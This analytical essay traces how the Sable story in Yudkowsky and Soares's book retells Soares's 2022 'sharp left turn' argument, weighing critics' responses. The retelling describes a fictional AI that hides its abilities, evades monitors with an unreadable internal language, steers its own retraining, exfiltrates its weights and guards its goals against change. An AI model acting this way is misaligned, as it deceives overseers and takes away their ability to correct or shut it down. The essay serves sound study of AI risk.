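# The sharp left turn in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": how the Sable story retells a 2022 argument

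## The book, its story and the 2022 claim

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humanity at practically every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from trying. The middle part of the book is a story in which an AI named Sable kills everyone.

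In June 2022 both authors had made a more technical claim. They argued that an AI's abilities will at some point carry over into new domains, but the good behaviour its makers trained into it will not. Soares named that point the "sharp left turn". The Sable story reads much like a fictional version of this claim.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon became more worried about superintelligence than eager for it, and turned the institute's attention to the danger. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director a year later and is now president. This history comes from Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a hostile but well-informed review in the magazine Asterisk. Collier calls Yudkowsky the founder of AI safety and describes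 MIRI as increasingly isolated within the field. Many AI safety researchers share the worry that AI systems could take over the world, but far fewer expect a single AI to surpass all of humanity in one uncontrollable burst, and most think they can learn something about future systems from today's.

The book has three parts. Chapters 1 to 6 argue that companies grow AIs instead of designing them, that AIs grown this way end up wanting strange things, and that a superintelligence that wants strange things has no reason to keep people alive. Chapters 7 to 9, under the title "One Extinction Scenario", tell the story. SuperSummary's study guide gives their titles as "Realization", "Expansion" and "Ascension". A company named Galvanic leaves its new model running on mathematics problems for sixteen hours, the model escapes its restraints, and three years later it is a superintelligence with no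 use for people. In the third part, chapters 10 and 11 argue that none of the current plans for safe AI will work, and the remaining chapters discuss what survival would take. One proposal would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

### Training, restraint and generalization

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Nobody sets these numbers by hand; they start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program compares these probabilities with the word that came next. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. The loss is about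 2.3 if that probability was 10 percent, about 0.7 if it was 50 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent.

Calculus then yields a slope for each weight: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. All the slopes together are the gradient. The program moves every weight one small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Then it repeats this with the next stretch of text, over trillions of words, in a process called gradient descent. Engineers choose the data and the step size, and they can watch the loss fall, but they do not choose what machinery the weights form. Yudkowsky and Soares devote their second chapter to this point, with the slogan that AIs are "grown, not crafted".

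Training on text prediction alone produces a model that can continue a document in any voice, including a nasty one, so developers train it further with other measures of success. They show the model examples of good answers, have people rate its answers, or set it problems with checkable solutions. In each case, gradient descent makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training applies the same methods to the model's conduct. A model scores well when it refuses to help with a weapon, defers to its operators or stays inside the computer system it has permission to use. The resulting habits are trained restraints, stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry and French and not separated from it. Companies also put separate monitoring programs around a model, as Galvanic does in the story. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a summary of the book quoted by I'd Rather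 Be Writing, describes what the industry has added so far as "superficial tendencies towards compliance".

Whether such habits are superficial depends on whether they generalize, meaning that they keep working in situations unlike those in training. As an example for abilities, Yudkowsky says you cannot build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learned in order to drive the first will also drive the second. Restraints can generalize too, as when a model that learned in English to refuse requests for bomb recipes also refuses them in Portuguese. But gradient descent only corrects errors on the training examples. Many different settings of the weights would score equally well on those examples and behave differently elsewhere, so developers cannot tell from a good training score which of them they have.

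Alignment poses a further difficulty that driving and French do not. Developers cannot let a dangerously capable AI try to kill its operators, mark the attempt as wrong and train again. They have to train the system while it is weak or confined, then rely on its alignment generalizing to situations where it is neither, which nobody can safely test in advance.

### The claim of 2022

In the sharp left turn, an AI's capabilities at some point begin to generalize far beyond its training, into domains where skill gives real power over the world, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The alignment it showed until then fails to generalize with those capabilities, so its makers lose control of it just as it becomes able to do great harm.

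Yudkowsky made the claim before it was called the "sharp left turn". He posted *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. It gives 43 reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the breadth of human ability) to be lethal. Item 21, in the copy on MIRI's site, ends: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Several nearby items make similar points. In item 12, Yudkowsky treats a rise in intelligence as itself a drastic change of situation, in which problems suppressed by a first patch may come back. In item 15, he expects fast gains in capability to break, at about the same time, many of the conditions that alignment depended on.

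Soares introduced the phrase ten days later, in a post titled "A central AI alignment problem". LessWrong's index of writing on the subject, *Sharp Left Turn*, dates the post to 15 June 2022, and MIRI republished it on its blog on 4 July. Soares wrote it with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. He said he was not terribly happy with it, but posted it on the theory that it was better than nothing. In the sentence that introduces the "sharp left turn", he says he is summarizing his point instead of arguing for it, but he gives reasons later in the post. His main reason is that many kinds of training push an AI towards the same effective ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals.

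Soares used the phrase to make a stronger claim than it usually carries now. LessWrong's short definition calls the sharp left turn a "scenario". Soares offered it as his guess about how AI progress will go, and he wrote that once capabilities generalize in this way, the failure of alignment follows "predictably". That is a forecast, which needs much more support than a scenario that only has to be possible.

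### What the authors claim for the story

In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". A plot combines many choices, and even if each is plausible, the chance that all of them come true falls quickly as their number grows. If ten independent choices each have an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the events leading to it, because many different sequences of events can end the same way. A short coda to the story illustrates this with chess. A person playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can predict that it will win without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares present only humanity's defeat as a prediction, on the condition that companies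 and countries keep racing to build more capable AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that they made some choices for the sake of the storytelling. In the supplement's list of questions, they give the reason for the setup as "Because it's plausible and easy to write", and explain that they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9. They consider this entirely possible but thought readers would find it less plausible. They put somewhat more weight on the details of the last chapter, such as the molecular machines and boiling oceans, and call the ending their "actual best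 guess" about what physics allows.

So it is not a serious objection to the book if some detail of Sable's construction never comes about. It is less clear whether the failure of Sable's restraints can be treated the same way. In the coda, the authors class Galvanic's safety measures as illustrations, along with the techniques used to build Sable and the strategies Sable adopts. But the prediction that humanity loses requires the restraints to fail somehow, because if they held, a more capable Sable would just be a more capable product. The authors can say that the failure could, and probably would, happen in some other way, but it is fair to ask them to defend the one they chose to show.

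A retelling of the story gives some idea of which parts can be replaced. AI in Context, a video series from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, made a 40-minute film of it and published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The film's Sable reasons in ordinary text instead of long vectors of numbers, and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 chips. The makers say they wanted to show that a risky situation does not require major breakthroughs in design. They also changed the passage closest to the 2022 claim, in which Sable comes to think in new ways and a safeguard fails to notice. The film therefore doesn't show whether the plot would work if Sable's design were changed but that passage were kept.

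### Grounds for linking the two

Yudkowsky and Soares do not connect the Sable story to the 2022 claim in the supplement's entries on the story, on AIs that repair their own flaws, or on reflection (an AI's reasoning about its own thinking and aims). The phrase "sharp left turn" does not appear in those entries, in the passages from the Sable chapters that AI in Context quotes, or in SuperSummary's retelling of all three chapters. The idea that the story descends from the 2022 claim is therefore an inference, based mostly on their similarity.

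The best evidence is a short fictional scenario in Soares's post. He imagines a team at "OpenMind" who train their AI to follow objectives given in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system takes its sharp left turn, the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and it starts wanting to deceive them. Galvanic, the company that builds Sable, closely resembles OpenMind but has a bigger budget. In the passages that AI in Context reproduces, Galvanic has been "diligent in training AIs to avoid escaping" and has tested its half-dozen clever tricks on earlier models. Sable then accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that they amount to a different language, with different content, and the trick that should have raised an alarm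 fails to do so. In both stories, the safeguards pass every test on the weaker system but fail when the system's thinking moves beyond what the tests covered.

The supplement also has an entry that comes close to restating the 2022 argument, with its pattern of early success followed by sudden loss. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* says that engineers might make some early progress in giving an AI humane goals, but that "all of that progress might be undone in an afternoon" if the AI reflects and finds it would rather have other goals. However, the entry is mainly about AIs that can rewrite themselves at will, which Sable cannot do on its first night or for a long while after.

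Other resemblances are weaker evidence. The diamond-hard molecular machines at the end of the story, made from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen of the air, closely resemble an example in Yudkowsky's 2022 list, but this shows only that he reuses his examples. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, an 80,000 Hours page of references for the film, includes Quintin Pope's essay "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn", but lists it under critiques of the authors rather than under the separate heading for critiques of the book.

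Collier, a critic of the book, traces its conclusions to an argument Yudkowsky was already making in 2006, that an AI which rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence would undergo "a sudden and extreme value shift" on the way. She writes that both he and Soares still believe this, "or at least Soares did as of 2022". Given the year and the subject, she probably means Soares's sharp left turn post. Her wording differs from his in a way that matters for Sable, because a shift in values suggests that the AI had acceptable goals and lost them. Soares wrote that when capabilities leap forward, the alignment is "revealed to be shallow", so the AI may never have had the goals its makers hoped for, only habits that looked like them while it was weak.

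## The 2022 argument step by step

In Soares's fictional example, the team at OpenMind has good reasons to think it has solved alignment, because its tests cover things that safety researchers want. If the systems pursue objectives given in English, that suggests people can direct them. Letting game characters remove them represents accepting shutdown, and leaving the *Minecraft* landscape alone represents not wrecking everything else while pursuing a goal. Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* that the systems learn to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, just as well as they learn to answer other questions.

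Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. Soares does not expect anyone to have trained it for its most impressive feats. People reached the moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering, and he expects an AI to master physics or bioengineering in the same indirect way. Eventually it could threaten the whole world more or less alone. He says that the capabilities improve "quickly" and that the alignment fails "in the same stroke", but he doesn't say how long this takes.

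An obvious objection is that someone else, perhaps a government, would have an AI almost as good and could use it to stop this one. Soares answers that evolution did produce one species that far surpassed all the others in how fast and high it can travel and how much cargo it can carry. He lists some counterarguments, such as that culture gave humans their lead and that nothing inside human culture could gain a similar lead over it. He declines to argue further, so the post leaves this part of the case mostly undefended.

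OpenMind's team trained the system to accept shutdown and to avoid wishful thinking, the error of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. Both kinds of training seemed to work, but only the training against wishful thinking holds up after the turn. Judging bad situations correctly makes an AI better at whatever it is trying to do, while accepting shutdown mostly benefits the operators.

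Soares thinks two better-known problems follow from this one: how to direct a capable AI at a chosen objective, and how to keep it corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected or shut down. Yudkowsky has long combined them in a puzzle in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. Producing strawberries rather than something else shows that the makers can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible. OpenMind's systems can follow directions and stop when told, but only while they are far too weak to copy a strawberry.

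### Why skills should carry over and restraints should not

Soares explains the difference using the idea of an attractor well, from physics. The well is like a bowl in which a marble released anywhere on the side ends up at the bottom. He thinks good reasoning is such a well. An AI that trades shares, one that proves theorems and one that plays *Minecraft* get very different training, but all of them score better if they keep accurate track of their situation, notice their mistakes and plan ahead. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where the same few laws apply whatever people are counting. An AI that reasons badly will therefore get many different corrections that all push it towards the same methods.

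The well has what Soares calls a free parameter, meaning a quantity that everything else leaves open. Here, that quantity is the objective the AI pursues. In the same way, a route planner's skill at finding short routes doesn't determine which address someone will type in. Soares sees no comparably strong force pulling an AI's objective towards the one its makers prefer.

Soares thinks this problem would arise even if the goal were much simpler than human values. In a follow-up of 12 July 2022, "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge", he considers an AI that only has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a known arrangement, but he thinks researchers have basically no idea how to make an AI that would still pursue it after the turn. They could train one to build diamond-like things in many environments, but he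 would expect it to do something else once its capabilities generalized.

The most serious objection is that training does teach the objective. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how well the AI's behaviour scored by the makers' standard, so each step should improve the AI's aims along with its skills. Soares attributes this objection to an imaginary version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar, and warns that he may be making the imaginary people in his post stupider than the real ones. The imaginary Hebbar argues that if the makers had exactly the right measure of success, they could simply train the system until it was both capable and aligned.

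Soares replies that this assumes all of the AI's gains in thinking come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, in the same way that much of what humans can do today is stored in culture and textbooks instead of genes. An AI might work out a better method, write it down and use it to find a still better one. This involves no gradient steps, so nothing corrects the AI's aims while its skills improve. He responds similarly to the observation that capabilities and alignment are closely coupled in current systems, saying he does not expect them to stay coupled in the way people want after the turn.

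The argument depends heavily on this reply, because the attractor well by itself shows only that something pushes hard on skills. To conclude that aims fall behind, Soares also needs the push on aims to be weak, or to stop while skills keep growing. How much an AI gains outside training depends on the particular system, and a developer could in principle measure it.

To explain why the restraints fail instead of surviving as harmless habits, he relies on instrumental goals, which are worth having because they help achieve many other goals. An AI that wants almost anything will usually get more of it if it is still running tomorrow. He writes that attempts to make the AI accept shutdown will "get steamrolled" once the system weighs those trained reflexes against the reasons to survive the day. This also suggests why the reflexes could look reliable beforehand. A weak system can do little with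 an extra day of running, so even a mild habit is enough to make it accept shutdown. A very capable system would give up much more by shutting down, but the habit is no stronger.

The reasoning is coherent but sparse. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by a DeepMind team, lists as a weakness that Soares's post offers little explicit argument and relies heavily on the comparison with human evolution. The review also includes researcher Richard Ngo's point that the structure Soares describes may support accurate thinking before, or instead of, the pursuit of goals. If so, the first superhuman systems might be tools that answer questions extremely well without pursuing goals. They would still have the general capabilities Soares describes, but with no objective of their own, they would have little reason to resist shutdown.

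### Alignment revealed as shallow, or alignment broken

Soares describes the failure of alignment in two ways that are easy to confuse. He first says the leap reveals that the alignment was shallow all along. A little later, he writes that the slide into the well is "liable to break" existing alignment properties, which means the AI had some good properties and lost them.

This example shows how an AI can do something terrible without any change in its aims. Soares gives no numbers, so the ones used here are invented. An AI solves mathematics problems for a company. It can solve a problem thoroughly on the company's computers (action A) or solve it less well (action B). Later, a leap in ability lets it seize thousands of computers belonging to other people and solve far more problems (action C). The intended objective is what the company wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The learned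 objective is what training put into the AI, which is closer to solving as many problems as possible.

| Action | Intended objective | Learned objective | When the AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: solve the problem thoroughly | 5 | 5 | From the start |
| B: solve it less well | 3 | 3 | From the start |
| C: seize other computers | −50 | 9 | Only after the leap |

The AI always takes the available action with the highest score on its learned objective. In training it can choose only between A, which scores 5, and B, which scores 3, so it picks A. The company wants A too, so gradient descent has nothing to correct, and no test that offers only A and B will find a problem. After the leap, the AI has the same objective but can also choose C, which scores 9. It picks C, although the company would still want A.

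In that version, the leap reveals a fault that was already there. The leap would cause the fault instead if only C's score under the learned objective were changed, so that it started at −50, the score the company would give it, and rose to 9 during the leap. In both cases, an outside observer would see the AI choose A throughout training and C afterwards.

They call for different precautions, though. If the 9 was there all along, developers have some chance of finding it in advance. They might describe C to the weaker system and see how it responds, offer it a simulated version of C in training, or examine the system's inner workings. If the score only changes during the leap, even a perfect inspection beforehand would find nothing wrong, so developers need protection that works during the change.

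Some cases fall in between. A weak system may be unable to understand what C is. It then has no score for C, and it is unclear whether the system was aligned. Soares's comparison with apes is closer to this case than to either of the others, because apes had no concept of passing on their genes and so could not have wanted to do it.

Most of what Soares writes suggests that the leap reveals a fault already in the AI's objective. In the July post he imagines an AI that has just taken the turn, and "misalignments which it previously didn't notice within itself" now matter. The *Threat Model Literature Review* interprets him the same way, explaining that the alignment techniques fail on advanced systems because they never set the goal correctly. When Soares writes about breaking, he mostly means the restraints. OpenMind's system did let the game characters remove it before the leap, but would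 not afterwards. Both descriptions can therefore apply to one AI, whose objective was wrong from the start and whose restraints were real until it had strong enough reasons to override them.

In a more radical version of the argument, training itself replaces the objective. A LessWrong review of Soares's post describes how this could happen. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together more or less pursue some goals. A single coherent planner would score better, so gradient descent moves the weights towards one. But the planner would store its goals differently from the rules of thumb, and a planner with quite different goals might score just as well, so nothing in the process carries the old goals over. The reviewer complains that many readers missed this part of the post, but also admits to not understanding the problem well and not having worked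 on it.

This mechanism operates during training, while the July post stresses gains made outside it. The difference matters for prevention because developers can pause training, save a copy of the AI and compare it with earlier ones. They have no such natural stopping points if the AI improves its own methods in the middle of a task.

### What the claim needs, and what would count against it

The sharp left turn does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and uses the gain to do so again. Soares says this is one way the turn could happen, but he has in mind something more like intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Humans have surpassed every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains. So an argument that AIs will be slow to improve themselves does not by itself refute his.

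He considers alignment a fairly normal scientific problem, although people attribute to him the view that it is extraordinarily difficult technically. He thinks it is made harder because people probably have to master it before they have had much time to work with general intelligences. He is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody is working on the parts he thinks are hard. He also says he isn't asking for guarantees, another view people attribute to him, and is happy to call an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

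In a footnote he addresses the objection that his claim is unfalsifiable because he seems ready to keep believing that alignment is hard however well AI systems behave. He replies that he is naming in advance some results he would not count against his view, such as language models learning to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He expects systems to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security.

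This defence is legitimate if both sides expect the same result. Suppose an AI with deep alignment passes a certain test 99 percent of the time and an AI with shallow alignment passes it 95 percent of the time. Someone who began with 50 percent confidence in deep alignment should rise only to 51 percent after a pass and fall to about 17 percent after a failure. The numbers are again invented, but they show how someone might reasonably treat a long record of good behaviour as weak evidence. If an AI with shallow alignment would often fail the test, though, a pass becomes good evidence against shallow alignment, so Soares needs some reason to think that such an AI would pass.

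He names some things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. He might also revise his view if AIs passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify those thresholds, but hopes he would recognize them. A full superintelligence developed without a sharp left turn would settle the matter, though he points out that this evidence would come too late to be useful.

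So the claim is falsifiable, but that does not help much with decisions before the event. The weak point is that Soares did not fix the thresholds in advance. AI systems have passed many thresholds since 2022, and he and his critics can each say that the results fit their view. The *Threat Model Literature Review* has the same difficulty. It lists the lack of current evidence for sharp left turns as a weakness of the argument, but notes that this lack is what one would expect under Soares's model. Soares concedes that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks people have already seen most of the evidence that could warn them. If he is right about that, the case has to rest on his reasoning about how AIs gain skills and aims.

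Steven Byrnes gives a more definite answer in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He is responding to a reader who, as he understood the objection, had become optimistic because no sharp left turn had happened yet. He writes that publicly available models in January 2025 could not yet, to any significant degree, combine producing new ideas, selecting among them, and building on the results without limit. His condition is easier to apply than a threshold Soares hopes to recognize on sight, because people can look for that combination in each new generation of models.

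People who work on current systems still disagree. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written by a researcher at Anthropic in late 2025, compares degrees of difficulty to feats of engineering. If developers can detect and evaluate the problems that arise, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and the author expects them to succeed. But the author also thinks there is little evidence so far to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme. The author is more moderate than Soares, allowing that alignment may turn out to be relatively easy, but agrees with him that good results so far prove little.

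Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, expects more warning. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he accepts some risk that alignment will fail to generalize when AIs become able to take over. But he thinks researchers can already use trial and improvement to work on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee systems more capable than people.

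### The argument as three claims

Soares's colleagues in the field did not all agree on what he was claiming. In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong of DeepMind tried to pin it down in "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model", a post that the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, lists under its entry on the subject. They divided the argument into three claims:

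1. An AI's capabilities will generalize far, into many domains that its training did not target.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People will be unable to step in, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the alignment fast enough.

The three claims don't require capabilities to generalize in all domains at the same time, or in a jump instead of gradually, though either would make the danger greater. Soares devotes most of his post to arguing that capabilities will generalize and that alignment will not follow. He does little to show that nobody could intervene, apart from the exchange about a rival government's AI.

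The DeepMind researchers had the most doubts about the claim that alignment techniques will fail. Krakovna later compared the argument with her team's agreed account of AI risk. That account includes capabilities that generalize far and people who fail to intervene, but not the full-strength claim about alignment techniques or either of the optional additions. She expects techniques to fall short on more powerful systems in some way, for example because tools for inspecting an AI miss its deceptive reasoning. But she doubts that the usual cause would be a leap that makes the techniques fundamentally inadequate.

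*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) surveyed eight members of the team about the items on Yudkowsky's list and found similar doubts. The items that most divided the group included the claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment and that intelligence has a simple core but alignment has none. One person suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment, and another wrote that the sharp left turn did not seem that likely.

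The researchers agreed much more that corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions purely for their results. Several of the eight accepted this but still thought the problem avoidable, since developers might not have to build AIs that reason that way without limit. The group was small and came from a single company. Its members largely accepted that an AI that pursued goals relentlessly would resist correction, but they disputed whether capable AIs have to become that relentless.

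In November 2022 Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, now joined by Shah, described the plan they considered most promising for getting through a sharp left turn. Developers would find a model with good goals before the turn and then rely on it to protect those goals. An AI with a goal has a reason to make sure its later versions share it, so a well-meaning AI might avoid ways of thinking that would corrupt its goals. The plan could fail if, for example, the model were too poor at introspection to notice small changes in its goals, or if it became able to reflect on them only during the turn, when it would be too late.

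To deal with shallow alignment, the plan has developers inspect each model for bad goals before the turn and start the search again if they find any. During the turn, the model itself would guard against its alignment breaking. But if the inspection had missed a wrong objective, the model would protect that objective just as carefully. The mathematics AI in the example would guard the 9 it gives to seizing other people's computers. When a reader raised this problem, Krakovna agreed that it was a significant challenge. She replied that a model sufficiently committed to being helpful would want people's feedback when its understanding of the world changed. If such an AI discovered that it could seize the computers, it would ask the company first.

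## What happens to Sable on its first night

Chapter 7 opens in the near future, when Galvanic has just finished training Sable, a reasoning model, which is an AI that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its engineers have given it long-term memory, latent reasoning, and the ability to think better by running on more machines. The events of Sable's first night depend on all three.

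An ordinary language model learns almost nothing lasting while people use it, because its weights stay fixed. Sable's memory is more like a person's. It "can learn, and remember what it has learned" (page 117 of the printed book, quoted in AI in Context's list of changes), so in the tenth hour of a task it can still build on what it worked out in the first.

Galvanic's scientists call the second feature a "parallel scaling law", meaning that Sable performs better the more machines it runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", a closer connection than teamwork. The training technique behind it is new, so nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what Sable will be able to do.

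At each step, a model that reasons in words computes a long list of numbers, uses it to choose one word, writes the word down and continues from there. Sable uses latent reasoning, which skips the word and continues from the list itself, a vector of 16,384 numbers. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits (zeros or ones), while 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each take up 262,144 bits. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but the difference suggests why an AI might lose information by putting every thought into words.

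It also means that nobody can read Sable's reasoning directly. One reader, in a discussion with Collier under *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to her review, quotes the book's account of why companies accepted this. They could not refuse the discovery without falling behind their competitors, and they reassured themselves that other AIs could imperfectly translate a little of the reasoning back into human words. Galvanic can therefore see little of Sable's thinking even before anything goes wrong.

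### Sixteen hours and a trillion vectors

Galvanic tests Sable on a large set of hard mathematics problems. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was still open when the book came out. Sable works on the set overnight, for sixteen hours, on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Each chip produces 100 vectors a second, and sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds:

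100 vectors × 57,600 seconds × 200,000 GPUs = 1.152 trillion vectors

Yudkowsky and Soares round 1.152 trillion vectors to "over 1 trillion" and convert that into human thinking time. They count one vector as one English word and imagine a person who thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day. At 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year, that person would need roughly 14,300 years to think a trillion words, which the book gives as fourteen thousand. The full 1.152 trillion would take about 16,400 years, so the rounding makes the claim slightly more modest. Counting a vector as a single word does too, if vectors hold more than words do.

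The conversion is less modest in another way, because it counts parallel thinking as if it were consecutive. A single chip produces 5.76 million vectors that night, which is exactly thirty days of the imaginary person's thinking. The fourteen thousand years come from adding up 200,000 of these months. Two hundred thousand people who each think for a month will not usually get as far as one person who could think for sixteen thousand years, because many ideas depend on earlier ones. Parallel scaling is supposed to close most of this gap. AI in Context counts it among the abilities that the most powerful models lacked but could plausibly have within a few years. The arithmetic is sound, but how much thinking it represents depends on parallel scaling, which is an invention in the story.

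### What Sable does with the time

Sable spends little of the night on the math problems. According to SuperSummary, it assigns roughly 13,000 parallel thought-processes to them and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. If each process occupies one chip, the problems get 6.5 percent of the run and the other work gets fourteen times as much. The share for the problems is about 75 billion vectors, or more than a thousand years for the imaginary person.

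A person with a very hard problem and plenty of time might also begin by studying, so this is not obviously disobedience. Sable's training included games, exercises in deception and complex problems, all of which rewarded it for seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently. This is close to Soares's argument that many different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a short answer for why Sable thinks as it does, which is that AIs are liable to have "weird and unintended preferences". On this night, though, Sable's preferences for learning more and wasting less look quite ordinary.

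In SuperSummary's retelling, Sable's way of thinking changes after one hour. By then it has produced 72 billion vectors, about a thousand years' worth by the book's conversion but less than two days' worth on any one chip. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the change to the difference between folk theory and scientific language, which has new concepts as well as new words. Galvanic designed its alarms and trained Sable's restraints around the old concepts, so the alarm that should go off doesn't, and the restraints no longer apply to what Sable is thinking.

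Collier and some of the book's defenders disagreed about how much of this is new. Under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she described Sable as an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and a new desire to escape. The reader who quoted the passage on latent reasoning objected that the book's answer to whether Sable's thoughts are unprecedented is "Not really", since companies had caught models thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. The reader also pointed out that people, not Sable, invented its reasoning in vectors. Collier accepted that correction but replied that Sable later develops a further way of encoding its thoughts, which its makers did not expect and cannot read.

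Each of them is right about part of the plot. Earlier AIs in the story had also wanted to avoid their makers' control, but Sable, unlike them, thinks in a way the safeguards don't detect and has a plan good enough to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask in the chapter whether Sable was lucky that its new language defeated the safeguards. They allow that Galvanic might have noticed and stopped the run with more thorough monitoring, but write that another company with fewer safeguards would then have gone ahead. In the supplement's entry *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they likewise say that if three responsible companies hold back, a reckless fourth can still build the superintelligence.

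That is a reasonable answer about the world, but it changes the argument. In 2022 Soares predicted that alignment would fail because of how AIs gain skills and aims. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that better tools might have caught the failure in time, and relies on competition to ensure that someone goes without them. A reader who thinks governments could restrain the fourth company has less reason to accept the story's outcome, even if its account of Sable's mind is entirely correct.

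### The plan and the next morning

With its restraints weakened, Sable recognises that it could accomplish more if its operators did not confine it. It has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it again the next day on the answers it gives that night. It therefore chooses its work so that this training will strengthen the thoughts it wants future copies to have. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the idea as a much more sophisticated version of something Anthropic's Claude tried in 2024.

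Sable solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it holds back because a proof would attract more attention than it wants (p. 128).

In the morning Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the results. They use gradient descent to reinforce the thinking that led to the solutions, which also reinforces Sable's plan. Later copies will tend to cooperate with each other and conceal their abilities. Within days Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, who start running it on their own networks.

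The quick release makes it harder to judge how careful Galvanic is. Yudkowsky and Soares place the company towards "the more paranoid end of the spectrum", with AI supervisors watching its models and honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They say they did this so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, complains that the team "conducts no real safety testing", even though its model can solve the Riemann hypothesis. The two descriptions are largely compatible, because Galvanic took precautions while developing Sable and monitored the run, but did little to examine the finished model before selling it. The supplement also has a companion entry explaining that Galvanic is insufficiently careful partly for the sake of realism.

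Kraus also points to a missed warning, a new language that the book says the AI interpreters "haven't made much sense of yet". He argues that if researchers were more cautious about such signs, a real Sable might struggle to hide its misalignment. The DeepMind researchers had in mind people who notice the problem too late or cannot fix it in time. Galvanic's failure is more ordinary, since the company had a warning sign but continued while the results were good.

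Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd of 80,000 Hours, who announced the AI in Context film in *New Video* (2026), adapted these scenes heavily. They had Sable reason in ordinary text and run as separate copies, and removed its long-term memory. They also simplified the set of mathematics problems and changed the scene in which Sable holds back the proof. Their Sable is closer to a crowd of present-day models than to one mind that thinks for thousands of years, so the book's figure would mean much less if applied to it.

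The film's Sable also adjusts its own weights, while the book's Sable influences the training that Galvanic will carry out. AI in Context explains this as a simplification that brings the story closer to current AI. The change matters more than that suggests, because the book's Sable is afraid of changing itself in this way.

### Three years without self-improvement

Once customers are running Sable, its copies begin to coordinate. Sable gets a copy of its weights out of Galvanic's control and acquires 2,000 GPUs of its own, one percent of the hardware it had on its first night. At the same speed per chip, it would need about 67 days to produce as many reasoning vectors as it did in those sixteen hours, so it has a strong reason to make itself smarter.

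Sable considers making itself more capable and decides against it. In SuperSummary's account of chapter 8, it realises that gradient descent would alter its fundamental goals, and it is not yet intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while keeping them. It faces the same problem its makers had, which is how to produce a more capable AI that still wants what its creator wants. On the first morning it had to accept training from Galvanic and could only try to influence the result, but it now controls its own weights and can leave them unchanged.

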